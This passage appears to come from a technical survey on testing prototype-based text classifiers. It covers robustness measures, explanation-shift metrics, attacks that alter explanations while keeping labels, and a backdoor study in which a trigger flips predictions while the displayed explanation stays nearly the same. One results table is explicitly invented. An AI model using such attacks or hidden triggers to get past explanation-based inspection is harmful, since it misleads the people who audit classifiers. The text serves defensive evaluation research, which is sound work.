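| Synonym | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.013 | 0.636 |
| Typo | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.076 | 0.626 |
| Punctuation | 0.398 | 0.174 | 0.443 | 0.580 |
| Negation | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.173 |

The other three models use standard attention or newer alternatives to it. One published divergence is 1.066, above the usual maximum of 1, so the scale is unclear and the values are only safe to use for comparing the models. ProtoT was more stable than the LLaMA-style model in four of the seven categories, including synonyms and typos, but less stable for punctuation, contractions and abbreviations. Mamba was more stable than ProtoT in six of the seven categories.

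The last row makes Mamba's stability less impressive. After a negation, its most likely next word stayed the same 99.2% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ProtoT. A model that ignored its input would be perfectly stable, so a robustness test needs edits that should change the output as well as edits that shouldn't. ProtoT balances stability and sensitivity reasonably well, although even its predictions changed more for synonyms than for negations. That comparison is rough because the synonym and negation sets contain different sentences.

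To find out whether the prototypes were involved, Yordanov and colleagues processed the edited sentence with the prototype weights from the original one, which fixed how much each channel contributed. If $J$ is the ordinary divergence and $J_{\text{fixed}}$ the divergence with fixed weights, their measure is

$$\text{PMR}=\frac{J-J_{\text{fixed}}}{J}.$$

They take a positive value as a sign that the prototypes support robustness, but more literally it means that part of the change in the output came from a change in the prototype weights. For synonyms, fixing the weights lowered the average divergence only from 0.113 to 0.109, so most of the change came from what the channels carried or from other parts of the model.

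These edits also differ from an attack because no algorithm searched for the most damaging ones. When Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase their test texts, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, with or without prototypes. But a network that handles ordinary rewording well can still fail against a search that tries hundreds of substitutes.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A network can resist word attacks because it relies on a shortcut. Suppose its prediction depends only on the "9/10" at the end of a review. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and "9/10" has hardly any, so the prediction would stay the same even if the attack replaced every word of praise. The attack success rate would be near zero, and the displayed neighbours would wrongly suggest that the network used the praise. DeepWordBug might change the prediction by removing a digit. If a network resists synonym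 swaps but changes its prediction after a small edit to a number, it is worth checking for a shortcut.

The explanation can also change when the label doesn't. If an edit reduces the gap between two class scores from 4 points to 2, the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.98 to 0.88, and the attack counts as a failure because the label stays the same. But different prototypes may now account for the remaining gap. To detect this, the tester has to save the similarities and contributions for the edited texts from failed attacks as well as successful ones.

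## Measuring whether the prototypes move with the prediction

The tester can use the saved similarities to sort each pair of original and edited texts into one of four groups, according to whether the edit changed the predicted class and whether it changed the top-k prototypes.

| Prediction | Top-k prototypes | What this shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The edit was too weak to alter the label or the list | Whether the label still depends on the same words |
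| Unchanged | Changed | The edited text ranks the prototypes differently | Whether the new order matters to the label |
| Changed | Changed | The list registers a change | Which word caused it, and whether a harmless edit would have changed the list too |
| Changed | Unchanged | The list leaves out what tipped the decision | How long a list would have to be to show it |

It is tempting to count a pair as a success whenever the label and the list both change or both stay the same. But a list that changed after every edit, harmless or not, would also change every time the label flipped. The tester therefore needs the difference between two rates:

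$$T=P(\text{list changes}\mid\text{label flips})-P(\text{list changes}\mid\text{label stays}).$$

If the list changes after 90% of successful attacks and 85% of failed ones, $T$ is only 5 percentage points, and a changed list is almost no help in telling whether the label changed.

Comparing individual word swaps is fairer than comparing whole attacks. A failed TextFooler attack ends only when there are no words left to try, so it has usually changed more of the text than a successful one. The tester can compare how often the list changes at the swap that flips the label with how often it changes at earlier swaps.

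An edit can flip the predicted label while barely changing the scores, as when a class that led by 0.01 points falls 0.01 points behind. Even a perfect display need not change in such cases, so the tester should record how far the scores moved as well as whether the label flipped.

### What a flipped label requires

The sum that located a planted cue among the prototypes works for any edit and any two classes A and B. Let the margin $M(x)=s_A(x)-s_B(x)$ be the lead of A over B, and let $v_j=w_{A,j}-w_{B,j}$ be the difference between the two weights of prototype $j$. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in similarity to prototype $j$ between the original text $x$ and the edited text $x'$. A bias, if there is one, cancels out, and the margin changes by

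$$M(x')-M(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\,\Delta_j.$$

If no similarity changes, every $\Delta_j$ is zero and the margin stays where it was. The same holds for every pair of classes in a network with more than two, so the full list of similarities cannot stay fixed while the prediction flips. The formula also gives a minimum size for the change. To overturn a lead of $M(x)$, at least one similarity has to move by

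$$\max_j|\Delta_j|\;\ge\;\frac{M(x)}{\sum_j|v_j|}.$$

With many prototypes or large weights, this minimum can be tiny.

The argument assumes that the text affects the output only through the prototype similarities. A connection that passed the encoder's vector around the prototype layer would violate this assumption. A tester can check for such a connection by running the edited text through the network while holding all the similarities at their original values. If there is none, the scores should exactly match those for the original text.

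Yordanov and colleagues ran a similar fixed-weight test on ProtoT, but ProtoT does have routes to the prediction that bypass the prototypes. Fixing the prototype weights lowered the average divergence from 0.398 to 0.322 for punctuation changes and from 0.208 to 0.186 for typos. It made almost no difference for abbreviations (0.417 to 0.415) and slightly raised the divergence for contractions. Yordanov and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that the routes around the prototypes dominate. ProtoT's prediction can therefore change a great deal while the prototype weights stay the same.

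### A flipped label behind an unchanged list

A shortened list gives no such guarantee, even in a network with no other route. In the penguin example by Soria and colleagues, the top prototype stayed the same while the prediction changed. The same can happen when every similarity moves only slightly. Suppose a network has six prototypes. Two favour class A with a weight difference of +1, and four favour class B with a weight difference of −1. An edit changes the similarities as follows:

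| Prototype | Weight difference | Similarity before | Similarity after | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| P2 | +1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| P3 to P6, each | −1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The margin before the edit is $0.90+0.80-4\times0.40=+0.10$, so the network predicts A. After the edit it is $0.88+0.78-4\times0.45=-0.14$, so the network predicts B. P1 and P2 are still by far the nearest prototypes, in the same order and at almost the same strength, so a list of the two nearest would not change. The four prototypes missing from that list account for 0.20 of the 0.24 drop in the margin.

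If the prototypes are instead ranked by their contribution to the predicted class, the edit changes both of the top two. Suppose the weights for class A are 1 for P1 and P2 and 0 for the others, and the weights for class B are the reverse. Before the edit, the list shows P1 and P2, which contribute 0.90 and 0.80 to class A. After the edit, the network predicts B, and the list shows two of the four prototypes P3 to P6, each contributing 0.45.

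This looks like a better explanation only because P1 and P2 have no weight for B. They would drop off the list after any flip to B, whatever caused it. When each prototype supports only one class, a list ranked this way follows the label by construction, so a change in the list is not evidence that the prototypes explain the change in prediction.

The ranking can also change without any change in the predictions. Adding 3 to all twelve weights in the example raises both class scores by the same amount, so the margin and the probabilities stay the same for every text. With the new weights, P1 and P2 contribute 3.60 and 3.20 to class A before the edit, and 2.64 and 2.34 to class B after it. Each of the other prototypes contributes 1.20 before and 1.80 after, so P1 and P2 stay at the top of the list. The top two prototypes can therefore change in one network and stay the same in another that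 makes identical predictions.

Contributions to the margin, $v_j\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x),p_j)$, avoid this problem because the added constant cancels. To find what caused a flip, the tester should rank the prototypes by their contribution to the change in the margin, $v_j\Delta_j$. In the example, this ranks P3 to P6 first.

### Measures of explanation shift

Top-k overlap is the simplest measure. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of top-k prototypes for text $x$, the overlap is

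$$O_k=\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}.$$

In a network with $m$ prototypes, two random lists of $k$ prototypes overlap by $k/m$ on average. For lists of five, that is 0.5 in a network with 10 prototypes and 0.005 in one with 1,000. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore what chance would produce in the small network, but in the large one it means that much of the explanation stayed the same.

Overlap ignores the order of the list. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all $m$ prototypes. If $r_j$ is the number of places that prototype $j$ moves, and there are no ties, it equals

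$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j r_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

It treats a swap at the bottom like a swap at the top, so in a network with 1,000 prototypes it mostly reflects prototypes that nobody sees. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. It compares the first entries of the two lists, then the first two, and so on, and multiplies each comparison by a shrinking factor:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|T_d(x)\cap T_d(x')|}{d}.$$

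The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a small value concentrates the weight on the first few entries. With short lists, the tester has to divide the result by $1-p^k$. Otherwise, two identical lists of five would score only 0.41 at $p=0.9$.

None of these measures uses the weights of the last layer unless the ranking already does. The displayed share of the margin change does use them:

$$D_k=\frac{\sum_{j\in T_k(x)}v_j\Delta_j}{M(x')-M(x)}.$$

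The measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when prototypes have opposing effects, so it is best to report the individual terms as well.

Class agreement is the share of the top-k prototypes that belong to the predicted class. The tester can assign a prototype to the class for which it has the largest weight or to the class of its displayed neighbours. The tester should note any prototype for which these classes differ.

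The measures give very different verdicts on the six-prototype example:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap of the two nearest prototypes | 1 |
| Rank correlation of all six similarities | 1 |
| Cosine between the two lists of six similarities | 0.998 |
| Fall in the similarity of the nearest prototype | 2.2% |
| Overlap of the top two by contribution to the predicted class (original weights) | 0 |
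| Displayed share of the margin change, two nearest prototypes | 17% |
| Class agreement of the two nearest prototypes | 1 before, 0 after |

The rank correlation and the cosine cover all six prototypes but still miss the flip, because four small changes in the same direction add up in the margin without changing the prototypes' order. Class agreement detects the flip because the two listed prototypes are for A while the prediction is B, so the reader can see that something outside the list decided the label.

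### How much the choice of measure matters

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) measured how much the verdict depends on the choice of similarity measure in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. They edited texts to change LIME's ranking of the words while keeping the predicted class fixed. An attack succeeded when the similarity between the old and new rankings fell to a threshold. On short tweets with a threshold of 50%, the success rate was 7% with rank-biased overlap at $p=0.9$, 40% with rank-biased overlap at $p=0.5$, 83% with a Spearman measure, 88% with the Jaccard index (shared words divided by all the words in either list) and 100% with a measure they call Kendall's tau. The explanation method and the classifier were the same throughout, but the edits differed because each measure also guided its own search.

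The 100% is partly due to an unusual definition of Kendall's tau, which normally counts pairs of items that appear in opposite orders. The formula Burger and colleagues print instead counts positions at which the two lists differ, so inserting one new word at the top shifts every later word and makes the lists differ at every position. Comparing prototype lists position by position would create the same problem.

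LIME also samples at random, and Burger and colleagues attribute much of the instability under their Kendall measure to LIME rather than to the edits. A prototype network normally computes the same similarities for the same text every time, so the tester can attribute any change to the edit.

They correct oversensitive measures by giving partial credit when a synonym replaces a word in the list. Prototypes need a similar correction, because exchanging one prototype for a near-duplicate with almost the same displayed neighbours lowers the overlap without changing what the reader learns. The tester could base partial credit on how similar the two prototypes are or on how many displayed neighbours they share.

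Two measures designed for prototypes come from image classification. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the most active prototype for each bird photograph and altered only the pixels outside the region the explanation highlighted, to weaken the match. They then measured the relative fall in the prototype's similarity and counted how many more prototypes of the wrong classes had overtaken it.

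| Network | Fall in similarity | Wrong-class prototypes that overtook it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |

ProtoTree lost the most accuracy, although its top prototype weakened by only 6.5%. The number of overtaking prototypes is a better warning sign here, presumably because it shows whether the top prototype weakened by a lot compared with the gaps between prototypes. It is also unreliable, since TesNet lost more accuracy than ProtoPool with fewer overtaking prototypes. For text, a tester should report at least one measure of the list and one of the margin.

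### Three encyclopedia entries

Sourati and colleagues used TextFooler to attack three DBPedia entries, including those on Saint Eigrad and the Diocese of Barra. The three pairs of original and edited entries seem to be the only published comparisons of this kind for a text prototype network. The labels in brackets are the classes of the training texts nearest to each prototype.

| Entry | Predicted class | Top two before | Top two after | Overlap |
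|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diocese of Barra | Place, then Place | P1, P14 (Place, Place) | P1, P14 (Place, Place) | 1 |
| Inta Ezergailis | Agent, then Agent | P2, P8 (Agent, Agent) | P2, P7 (Agent, Work) | 0.5 |
| Saint Eigrad | Agent, then Place | P2, P8 (Agent, Agent) | P1, P14 (Place, Place) | 0 |

Sourati and colleagues attribute the two correct predictions to the prototypes staying the same. They did stay the same for the Diocese of Barra, but not for Inta Ezergailis, a Latvian American scholar at Cornell University. The edit changed her from a "professor emerita" to a "poet and scholar", and P7, a prototype associated with works, replaced P8, which is associated with people. The label stayed the same even though half of the displayed prototypes changed, so unchanged prototypes can't explain this prediction.

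The new prototype may even be appropriate. The edit changed the meaning, since a poet has a closer connection to works than a retired professor, and an encoder should respond to that change. The explanation therefore need not stay the same. The paper shows no neighbours for P7 or P8, so readers can't judge whether these prototypes fit.

For Saint Eigrad, the prototype list changed when the prediction became wrong. P2's displayed neighbours are a Russian footballer and a character from an American soap opera, while P1's are a US Marine Corps air station in Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort. Class agreement is 1 both before and after the edit, so the explanation of the wrong answer is as coherent as that of the right one. Agreement between the prototypes and the prediction therefore does not show that the prediction is correct.

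The strength of this pair as evidence depends on how the prototypes were ranked. Sourati and colleagues describe them as the top two used by the last layer, which suggests that the weights played a part, but they don't report similarities, weights or contributions. If they ranked the prototypes by contribution to the predicted class, the change from Agent to Place prototypes follows almost automatically from the change of label. If they ranked them by similarity alone, the pair is better evidence that the entry moved towards the places in the encoder's space.

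The wording of the entries is also uncertain. TextFooler replaces single words with single words, but in the printed pairs "Diocese" becomes "Episcopal seat", and "professor emerita" becomes "poet and scholar". Sourati and colleagues say that the neighbours shown in a companion table are summaries, and these entries probably are too, so we can't be sure which words the attack changed. They attribute the error to the replacement of "saint" with "street". They may well be right, but testing this would require undoing each swap separately and recomputing the margin.

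The three chosen examples also include only one flipped label, so they can't show how often the prototype list stays the same when a label flips. Sourati and colleagues could have estimated this share, since they aimed for 800 successful edits per attack. Recording the top-k prototypes for all 800 would give the share with an unchanged list, with a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points. If the list changed in all 800 cases, the true share would very likely be below 0.4%.

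### Edits that change the explanation but not the label

TextFooler searches for a flipped label, so it finds changed explanations only by accident. Other attacks search for them directly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) attacked a ranking of training examples by their influence on the prediction, which is close to what a prototype network displays. The classifier distinguished roses from sunflowers, and the ranking covered 1,000 training images. A barely visible change to the pixels, aimed at the three most influential images, left on average only two of the top five in place. In one case, the classifier became more confident in its sunflower prediction, while the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random pixel changes of about the same size lowered the rank correlation with the original ranking only to 0.8.

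For text, researchers have mostly attacked word scores. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced TextExplanationFooler. If $a(x)$ is the list of word scores for text $x$ and $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class, the attack looks for

$$\max_{x'}\;d\big(a(x),a(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat y(x')=\hat y(x),\qquad d=\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the old and new word scores, so $d$ is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for opposite ones. The search works like TextFooler's, but it ranks words by how much masking each one changes the word scores rather than the class probability. It then discards every synonym that changes the predicted class and, from the rest, chooses the one that moves the word scores farthest from the original. It stops when the share of changed words reaches a limit.

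Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets, with six kinds of classifier and three ways of scoring words (gradients, integrated gradients and attention). On all of them, the attack lowered the correlation much further than random synonyms did. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word. The attack was only slightly weaker when it took words in random order but still used the best synonyms. When it ranked the words but chose synonyms at random, it was only slightly better than a fully random attack.

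The edits often damaged the text. In a news item about Romania's efforts to attract an American base, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", so the edited item is about a different person. The correlation fell to −0.07 while the classifier's confidence in its label stayed at 0.97. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled fixed lists of common replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "avowed" for "said". Applying these lists lowered the correlation without access to the classifier under attack, but no careful reader would accept the wording.

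The successor, TransformerExplanationAttack, addresses this weakness. In Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, the measure of fragility is the change in the explanation per unit of change in the text:

$$\kappa(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{d\big(a(x),a(x')\big)}{d_{\text{text}}(x,x')},\qquad\hat y(x')=\hat y(x).$$

The text distance in the denominator comes from a sentence encoder or from how much lower a probability a language model assigns to the new wording. A large shift in the explanation therefore gives a higher value after a tiny edit than after a clumsy one. Like BAE, the attack takes its substitutes from a masked language model. For "press the delete key", the older attack produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6, while the new one produced "hit the delete key", with a correlation of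 −0.05.

When changing up to 40% of the words, the new attack found higher fragility values than the older attack across 16 combinations of classifier and scoring method per dataset. The values were mostly 30% to 50% higher with the sentence encoders, and 50% to 150% higher with the language model's probabilities. Adding a full-sized language model made the search about twice as slow, but using a smaller model and masking several words at once brought the time back to that of the older attack.

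The ratio is only as reliable as the text distance it divides by. One edit changed "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", but the sentence encoder still gave the two texts a similarity of 0.97. Testers who use this ratio need people to check the edits, as they do for attacks on the label.

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of edit on 872 sentences from film reviews. The classifier was RoBERTa, and the word scores came from integrated gradients. An attack succeeded when the label stayed the same and the similarity between the old and new scores fell below a threshold.

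| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Misspelling the most important word | 86.0% |
| Synonyms | 67.1% |
| Different forms of the same word | 39.5% |
| Deleting unimportant words | 32.1% |

The tester chooses the threshold, so these rates have no absolute meaning, but their order is informative. Misspelling the most important word changed the explanations most, and Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the word's score spreads to other words once the classifier no longer recognises it. A correct explanation should therefore show some of this change.

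### Aiming the same search at the prototypes

The results for word scores don't carry over directly to prototypes. An edit replaces some of the words whose scores the tester is comparing, whereas the prototypes are the same before and after. Gradients can also swing sharply while the output barely moves. Similarities can't do this relative to the encoder's vector. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the vectors of the original and edited text, and let $\hat p_j$ and $\hat p_l$ be two prototypes, all scaled to length 1. If prototype $j$ leads prototype $l$ by a cosine similarity of $g$, the edit can reverse their order only if

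$$\lVert u'-u\rVert\cdot\lVert\hat p_j-\hat p_l\rVert\;\ge\;g.$$

When the gap is wide, the list therefore changes only if the edit moves the vector a long way, but a small move can change it when the prototypes have almost equal similarities.

To attack the list, the tester can keep the steps of TransformerExplanationAttack and replace the distance between word scores with a measure of prototype shift. The search then needs the similarities as well as the predicted class. Top-k overlap is a poor guide for it, because the overlap stays at 1 until a prototype actually leaves the list, so most single-word swaps look equally useless. A smoother target is the lead that an outside prototype $l$ gains over a displayed prototype $j$:

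$$\max_{x'}\;\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'),p_l\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'),p_j\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat y(x')=\hat y(x).$$

Once this is positive, $l$ ranks above $j$. The tester can try every pair near the cut-off, or choose a misleading prototype as $l$ and see whether an edit can bring it into the explanation. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes a targeted attack of this kind on an audio prototype network, in which small changes to a recording pushed its representation towards a randomly chosen prototype. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent attack on a text prototype network.

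A successful search may change the ranking of the prototypes while barely changing their contributions. In Friedrich and colleagues' restaurant review example, the two nearest prototypes have similarities of 0.90 and 0.84, so an edit that lowered the first similarity to 0.83 would swap their ranks. But the first prototype has a weight of only 1.21, so its contribution would fall by about 0.08, compared with a total of 8.77 for the four largest contributions. The tester should therefore report the change in contributions alongside the change in rank, and run random synonym swaps with the same word limit as a baseline.

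When an edit preserves the meaning but the prototype list changes a lot, the display may still be accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues note that under their own attack, the explanation can describe the network correctly at both inputs while the network's behavior changes abruptly between them. In a prototype network, the new list shows similarities that the network did compute, so the encoder is the place to look for the instability.

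## When the prototypes stay the same but the decision basis moves

After an edit, the words behind a prediction may change completely while the prototype list stays the same. This can mislead the reader, who would at least see that something had happened if the list had changed.

This can happen because a text prototype network uses the words of a text only to compute its vector $f(x)$. The similarities, the contributions and the choice of displayed neighbours all follow from that vector. If $E$ stands for everything the network does with the vector to produce an explanation, then

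$$f(x)=f(x')\;\Rightarrow\;E(f(x))=E(f(x')).$$

Two texts with the same vector therefore get the same prototypes and the same prediction, even if their words differ. Their decision bases can still differ, because the basis depends on what the network would predict if a word were removed. The network makes that prediction from the vector of the shortened text, and the two shortened texts can have different vectors even though the originals share one.

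The argument doesn't cover highlights found by deleting words from the input and rerunning the encoder, since these depend on more than one vector.

### A toy encoder

Suppose an encoder detects two features of a review. Let $s=1$ if the review contains praise and $c=1$ if it contains "9/10", with both 0 otherwise. The encoder adds them up:

$$f(s,c)=s+c.$$

The network has a positive prototype at 1 and a negative one at 0, and the nearer prototype decides the label.

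| Review | $(s,c)$ | Vector | Prediction | After deleting the rating | After deleting the praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was delicious | (1, 0) | 1 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| We had the soup, 9/10 | (0, 1) | 1 | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| The food was delicious, 9/10 | (1, 1) | 2 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| We had the soup | (0, 0) | 0 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

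The first two reviews lie exactly on the positive prototype, so the network shows the same neighbours for both. If those neighbours contain only praise, the explanation suggests that both predictions are based on praise. However, deleting the praise changes only the first prediction, and deleting the rating changes only the second.

The third review contains both features, and deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction. A tester who adds a rating to a positive review and then removes it would therefore see no effect. Adding the rating and then deleting the praise reveals the problem. The vector goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, so the explanation is the same as at the start, but the prediction now depends on the rating.

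### How close real encoders come

Real encoders rarely give two texts exactly the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard decoder-only language models, which predict the next word, almost surely give different inputs different vectors at the last token, both at random initialisation and after ordinary training. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two inputs with the same vector. The proof doesn't directly cover encoders such as BERT, which most text prototype networks use, but identical vectors are probably just as rare there.

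Different vectors don't solve the problem, however, because the network can ignore the difference. Let the toy encoder produce a second number that distinguishes praise from ratings:

$$f(s,c)=\big(s+c,\;0.1\,(s-c)\big).$$

Now "The food was delicious" has the vector (1, 0.1) and "We had the soup, 9/10" has the vector (1, −0.1). With prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 0), both reviews have a squared distance of 0.01 from the positive prototype and 1.01 from the negative one, so their explanations are still identical.

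A larger network has even more room for this. A BERT vector has 768 numbers, and a layer with 10 prototypes reduces it to 10 similarities. With squared distances, each possible set of similarities generally corresponds to a 758-dimensional family of vectors. A network with 1,000 prototypes usually computes enough similarities to determine the vector, but a reader who sees only the top five can't determine it from those.

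The vectors also need only be close. If they are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, the triangle inequality limits the change in the distance to any prototype:

$$\Big|\,\lVert f(x)-p_j\rVert-\lVert f(x')-p_j\rVert\,\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Nothing similar limits the change in the decision basis, which can switch from praise to a rating however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Training can bring a review with praise and a review with a planted cue closer together. If they have the same label and the same nearest prototype, the clustering loss reduces each one's distance to that prototype and does nothing to keep the two apart.

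Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) showed directly in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* that text models can treat unrelated texts as similar. They searched for texts that are unrelated to a given text but that a model rates as close to it. A paraphrase detector accepted these texts as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. Inserting such texts into irrelevant documents raised the documents' median search rank from 1,000 to about 10. In a system that suggests replies, a jumble of words about buying drugs from a Canadian pharmacy ranked first as a reply to someone who had disliked veterinary school.

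Song and colleagues had full access to the models, and many of the texts they found were nonsense. Their results show that texts with unrelated content can get high similarity scores, but not how often this happens with ordinary texts. They didn't test prototype networks.

Showing more prototypes doesn't remove the problem either. Soria and colleagues developed explanations that list enough similarities to guarantee the predicted class. Their CIFAR-10 image classifier had at most 100 prototypes, and explanations that listed them in order of similarity needed 41 on average (37 for correct predictions and 62 for wrong ones). *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to other types of prototype network. The guarantee covers every input whose vector meets the listed conditions. In the toy example, it would cover both "We had the soup, 9/10" and "The food was delicious", so even a formally complete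 explanation of the scores can't distinguish the two.

Smaller units help only if the cue and the evidence are in different units. The model in *Learning to Explain* (2025) compares each sentence with the prototypes and adds up the sentences' class scores. If a reviewer writes "9/10" as a separate sentence, the reader can see how much it contributed to the total. In "The food was delicious, 9/10", the praise and the rating share one vector again.

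### The evidence-deletion test

The path through the toy example can serve as a test. The version below is built from the same-vector argument, and nobody appears to have published results from it. Ravuru and Srivastava remove a cue without changing the meaning. This test instead removes the evidence and leaves the cue in place.

It needs a network that has demonstrably learned a planted cue. A neutral word such as "honestly" works better than a rating, because a review that says only "9/10" still expresses an opinion. If "honestly" signals a positive label, the tester makes four versions of each positive review:

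| Version | Example | Real evidence | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The food was delicious | Yes | No |
| B | Honestly, the food was delicious | Yes | Yes |
| C | Honestly, the food was Italian | No | Yes |
| D | The food was Italian | No | No |

The example replaces "delicious" with a neutral word because a plain deletion would leave a broken sentence, which could affect the prediction in its own right. The procedure is as follows:

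1. Find the words that carry the real evidence. People can mark them, or the tester can use an ordinary classifier trained without the cue and remove words until its prediction changes.
2. Have people check that versions C and D no longer support the label.
3. Run all four versions and save the predictions, similarities and contributions.
4. Keep the reviews for which the network predicts the correct label on A and C but not on D.
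5. Compare the top-k prototypes for A and C, using the measures of explanation shift from the previous section.
6. Check whether any neighbour displayed for C contains the cue.

For the reviews kept in step 4, the decision basis has moved from the evidence to the cue. Removing the evidence from A or the cue from C gives D and changes the label, so A's prediction depended on the evidence and C's depended on the cue. Version B isn't needed to prove this, but it shows whether adding the cue moved the prototypes before the evidence was removed.

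The prototypes "barely change" if they move no more from A to C than they do after harmless edits of the same size, such as synonym swaps that people have approved. The tester should fix this limit before looking at the results. The score is then

$$R=\frac{\text{reviews with a moved basis, stable prototypes and no visible cue}}{\text{reviews with a moved basis}}.$$

A high score means the display usually gives the reader no hint that the prediction now depends on the cue. Readers may still miss the cue when the score is low, because it counts as visible if even one displayed neighbour contains it. That can happen by chance, as seen in the counts of cues among displayed neighbours.

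### Reading the results

The tester also runs the four versions through a prototype network trained without the cue. This control is needed because a prediction that survives deletions doesn't prove that the network used the planted cue. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that repeatedly removes the least important word while the prediction stays the same. The remaining text was often one or two words long and looked like nonsense, yet the models were as confident as before. People were less accurate on the shortened texts.

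The tester shouldn't use the control network to choose which words to delete. Removing words until the control's prediction changed would guarantee that its predictions didn't survive the deletions, so the comparison would be uninformative.

The following invented results are for 200 positive reviews that each network classifies correctly in version A. "Survives" means that the network still predicts the positive label on version C.

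| Network | Survives | Basis moved | Prototypes also stable | Cue also hidden | $R$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with cue | 180 | 160 | 140 | 130 | 81% | The display hides the change |
| 2, with cue | 180 | 160 | 140 | 10 | 6% | The prototypes stay the same, but their neighbours show the cue |
| 3, with cue | 180 | 160 | 15 | 10 | 6% | The prototypes move with the basis |
| 4, with cue | 50 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 75% | The network rarely relies on the cue alone, so $R$ says little |
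| Control | 30 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Not useful | The edits removed the evidence, and the cue has little effect |

Networks 2 and 3 have the same score for different reasons, so the tester should report the counts as well as $R$. If 120 predictions had survived in the control, it would probably mean that the edits had left too much evidence in the reviews, and the tester would have to redo the edits.

With 160 reviews, a score of 81% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the reviews were independent, but they aren't, because a prototype shows the same neighbours for every input. In a network with 10 prototypes, most positive reviews may get nearly the same list of neighbours, so the cue is visible for almost all of them or almost none. Training the network several times gives a better estimate of the uncertainty than adding reviews.

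The test also depends on which class the reviews come from. Version D is neutral, but the network has to assign it to some class. If the network classifies neutral reviews as positive, few positive reviews pass step 4, and the tester should use negative ones. For ProtoTEx, the test works only on sentences with propaganda, since the others have no comparable evidence to delete.

### A demonstration with images

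Baniecki and Biecek (2025) provide the clearest evidence that a prototype display can hide a cue, in *Birds look like cars*. They altered medical image classifiers so that a small pattern in a corner of the image, called a trigger, would change the prediction while the explanation stayed close to the original. The classifiers were PIP-Nets, prototype networks whose class scores are also weighted sums. The two tasks were to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions and normal from abnormal bone X-rays.

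The success rate in the table is the share of triggered images whose predictions changed. The last two columns give a misalignment score that compares the altered network's internal representation of an image with the original network's representation of the same image without a trigger. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Task | Encoder | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Misalignment without trigger | Misalignment with trigger |
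|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 86.3% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| Skin | ResNet-50 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 5.40 | 6.18 |
| Skin | ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% | 87.5% | 91.0% | 6.55 | 7.81 |
| Bones | ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 1.47 | 1.77 |
| Bones | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 5.53 | 8.94 |
| Bones | ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 3.17 | 4.22 |

The trigger raised the misalignment by a factor of only 1.3 on average. In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek let the explanation change to provide misleading evidence for the new prediction, and the factor was 26. An altered network can be hard to detect from its accuracy on ordinary images. The skin classifier with ConvNeXt-T lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on these images, but the trigger changed 91% of its predictions.

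Despite these numbers, the displayed prototypes could still have differed, because at least one prototype score has to change when the prediction does. In one published example, the new prediction came mainly from a single additional prototype that looked plausible. The misalignment score has no natural scale and covers the whole internal representation. The paper doesn't report how often the top-k prototypes stayed the same or how often the trigger was visible. With certain triggers or corners, the attack failed because the prediction didn't change or the explanation highlighted the trigger.

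Looking through all the prototypes wouldn't have revealed the problem, because PIP-Net illustrates them with ordinary images, and none of these contained a trigger. A planted cue is easier to find this way, because the training texts displayed as neighbours include texts with the cue.

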